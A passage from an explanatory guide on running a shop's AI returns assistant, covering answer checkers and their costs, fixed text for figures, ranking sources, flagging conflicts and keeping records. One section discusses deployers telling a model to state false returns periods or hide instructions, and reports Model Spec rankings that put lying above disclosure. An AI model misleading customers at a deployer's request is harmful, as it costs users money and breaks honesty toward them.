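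Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what each error costs. Say an employee takes over every stopped answer, at a cost of £3. As in the earlier examples, one wrong answer in ten costs a customer £240, so a wrong answer costs £24 on average. If *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong, stopping it makes sense when

$$p \times £24 > £3, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 12.5\%$$

About 46% of the stopped answers are wrong, so the checker easily passes. It costs £2,625 in staff time and prevents £9,600 in losses.

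If the shop made the checker more sensitive, so that it caught 95% of contradictions but flagged 30% of good answers, it would stop another 75 bad answers and 2,375 good ones. Only 3% of these extra stops would be justified, and the shop would spend £7,350 to prevent £1,800 in losses. For a travel company whose wrong answers cost customers £300 on average, the threshold is 1%, and the same change would prevent £22,500 in losses.

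When a flag costs less to handle, it makes sense to flag answers at a lower threshold. If the system first has the model retry each flagged answer, at 5p a time, the shop can afford the setting that flags more answers. The system would send employees only the answers that are flagged twice.

Checking saves less money when errors are rare. With a 1% error rate, the original checker stops 80 bad answers and 495 good ones, preventing £1,920 in losses at a cost of £1,725. Abbas and colleagues ran into the same difficulty, because claims from memory were so rare that even their best method for spotting them wasn't accurate enough to act on.

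The result also depends on whose losses the shop counts. If only three in ten customers who lose money complain, and the shop refunds only them, a wrong answer costs the shop £7.20 on average. At a 1% error rate, the checker would cost £1,725 and save the shop only £576, so the shop would switch it off. If the shop had to compensate all ten, it would leave the checker on.

### Fixed text for prices, refunds and deadlines

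A deployer can avoid many conflicts over important figures by not letting the model write those figures. Employees keep a table of approved sentences, such as "Coats must reach us within 30 days of delivery." The model identifies which product and question the customer means, and ordinary software inserts the sentence. Ideally, the same table also supplies the returns page, so that the page and the assistant's answers give the same figures.

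When the answer is fixed text from a table, the model can no longer turn 30 into 60, but it can still pick the wrong row, such as the one for scarves. The table can also be wrong, as with Paddy Power's swapped jackpot labels. Fixed text also works badly for combinations, such as a coat that a loyalty member bought in a sale, unless someone has written a row for them. It suits a short list of common questions where a wrong figure costs money, and the assistant can answer the rest in its own words.

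### When the source is wrong

Suppose the shop's returns page reads "We do not accept returns of sale coats", and a UK customer who bought one online asks three days after delivery whether she can return it. She has a legal right to cancel within 14 days, so an assistant that quotes the page accurately will mislead her, even though it passes every check described so far.

The assistant therefore needs an order of authority among texts. For a UK shop, it could be:

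1. the law in force
2. the customer's own contract, including the terms that applied when she bought and any promise the shop made to her
3. the shop's current policy page
4. summaries, such as FAQs and the government's plain-English guidance
5. the model's memory

A higher text overrides a lower one only where the two conflict. The 14-day right is a minimum, so a page that offers 30 days is still valid. Where the law fixes the exact figure, as with German book prices or US federal pensions, a more generous page does not change it.

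The order also affects which version the assistant should fetch. A new customer needs today's page, but one who bought in February needs February's terms, even if the shop added an exception for coats in March. Each policy should therefore include its start and end dates. Ahmed and colleagues' tests showed that the end date matters most.

It is easier for the assistant to recognize that a statute outranks the shop's page than to interpret the statute correctly. If it overrides the page based on its own reading, it may have missed an exception two sections later. In the sale coat example, it could tell the customer that online buyers usually have 14 days to cancel, link to the government's guidance, and ask an employee to confirm. It should also report the page to the shop so that other customers don't encounter the same error.

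### Telling the user about the conflict

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, gives a useful rule of thumb that the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. It ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong.

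The assistant doesn't need to mention every conflict. If an old FAQ entry gives 60 days and a later page that clearly replaced it gives 30, the assistant should just answer 30. It should mention the old figure if the customer has already seen it or heard it from the assistant, because otherwise she won't know which to believe.

If the assistant can't tell which text is current, it should give both figures and recommend whatever is safe under either. For example, it could say, "Our returns page gives 30 days for coats, but another page gives 60. Please send it back within 30 days unless we confirm the longer period." Meeting the earlier deadline is little trouble for the customer and protects her whichever page is right.

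Deployers can't assume that a model will point out a conflict unprompted. Five of the six models that Abbas and colleagues tested objected to a false passage in less than 1% of cases. A shop can test its own assistant by putting two conflicting pages in a trial copy of the site.

### When the deployer's instructions are the problem

A shop might tell its assistant to give customers a false returns period. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a model should by default not mislead users, either by making false statements or by leaving out something that would change their understanding. The deployer, which OpenAI calls the developer, can override that default with explicit instructions, but not with implicit ones. "Tell customers they have 60 days" might therefore justify giving that false figure, but "Make our returns policy sound generous" wouldn't.

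The Spec gives the example of a bot called Fred, whose deployer wants to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks about this, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI adds that the model should follow such instructions "without trying to police the truth", although a business that uses OpenAI's models to mislead people may be breaking OpenAI's usage policies.

A good reason to let deployers override a source is that the source may be out of date. If the shop extended the period to 60 days last night and hasn't updated its page, the instruction is right, and an assistant that "corrected" it would mislead customers. This justifies trusting the deployer about its own policies, but not repeating a statement that would cost the user money when the assistant has strong evidence that it is false.

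OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends the requirement of explicit instructions by arguing that they keep any departure from the truth "transparent and legible". That works when the user gives the instruction, but the coat buyer can't see what the shop told its assistant, so the departure isn't transparent to her. OpenAI also acknowledges there that its production models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

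Suppose the shop secretly tells its assistant to offer refunds only to customers who mention their legal rights. If the assistant can't answer a customer without revealing that instruction, the 2025 Spec ranks its options, from best to worst, as refusing to answer, misleading her by omission, lying outright, and revealing the instruction. Of the first three, refusal is best for the customer because she at least knows to ask somewhere else.

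In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version of the spec organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found the order of authority among OpenAI, deployers and users fundamentally unchanged. Mowshowitz also contrasted OpenAI's reliance on rules with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

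The version of that constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 gives deployers less freedom on this point. They can restrict what Claude discusses and give it a different name and personality, but they can't have it work against the users it is serving, and the constitution's honesty norms apply whatever they instruct. Under these rules, Claude could decline to discuss returns but shouldn't state a return period it knows to be false.

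If a shop tells a model to state a returns period that the shop knows is false, the model's compliance doesn't protect the shop. In English law, the instruction would be strong evidence of fraud.

### Correcting an answer that someone has read

If the shop discovers the error before the customer orders, it can solve the problem by telling her the correct figure, because she can then decide whether to buy. Fixing only the page or the assistant doesn't help a customer who read "60 days" yesterday and has no reason to ask again.

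Suppose the shop finds the error and emails her ten days after her coat arrives, while she still has time to return it within the 30-day limit. If "60 days" was only a careless misstatement, she can hardly claim that she kept relying on it after reading the email. An email on day 29 would be too late to help, since the coat must reach the shop by day 30. But if "60 days" was a term of the contract, even an early email doesn't shorten the period, because under English law one side can't change a contract alone.

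The shop can avoid that argument by correcting the figure and honouring the old one: "We told you that you had 60 days to return your coat. Our limit for coats is 30 days, but we will accept yours for the full 60." At the error rate in the earlier examples, honouring wrong answers costs about 24p for each answer the assistant gives. Refusing can cost more. Air Canada could have paid Jake Moffatt the $650.88 difference in fares, but had to pay $812.02, plus staff time and publicity. A quick correction would also help the shop under New York's proposed chatbot law, which includes a 30-day cure period.

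The shop needn't honour an answer that the customer dictated or knew was wrong, and it mustn't honour one that the law forbids, such as a discount on a fixed-price book. If a large sum is involved, a person should review the answer before the shop honours it.

When the customer asks for a return on day 45, the assistant should search her earlier chats as well as the returns page before refusing. If it finds that it told her "60 days", it should acknowledge the earlier answer and pass her to an employee who can authorize the refund. If she wasn't signed in, her screenshot may be the only copy available, and the employee should be able to accept it. The shop should then find the other customers who received the same answer and add the question to its tests of the assistant.

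### What to keep

Asking the same question again a month later proves little, because the model may answer differently and the page may have changed. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore judges each output against the evidence that the system kept from that same run. If evidence is missing, it recommends reporting that instead of treating the answer as supported. For each conversation, the shop should keep:

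- the full text, with times
- the passages the model received, and the version of the cited page that was live at that moment
- the versions of the model, the instructions and the checker, with the checker's verdict
- any later correction or refund, and who approved it

Saved copies of a page take up very little space. If the returns page changes twice a year, the shop needs two copies a year, and each chat only has to record which copy applied. The copies contain no personal data, so the shop can keep them long after it has deleted ordinary chats. It has good reason to keep a disputed chat until the dispute is over. It should also let customers download their own chats, so that the business isn't the only side with the evidence.

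These records will sometimes help claimants, which may worry a deployer's lawyers. A log with six complaints about the same wrong answer would be damaging in court. But without records, the shop can't show that it tested the assistant properly, that the customer wrote the answer herself, or that the fault arose because the developer's software cut a passage in the wrong place.
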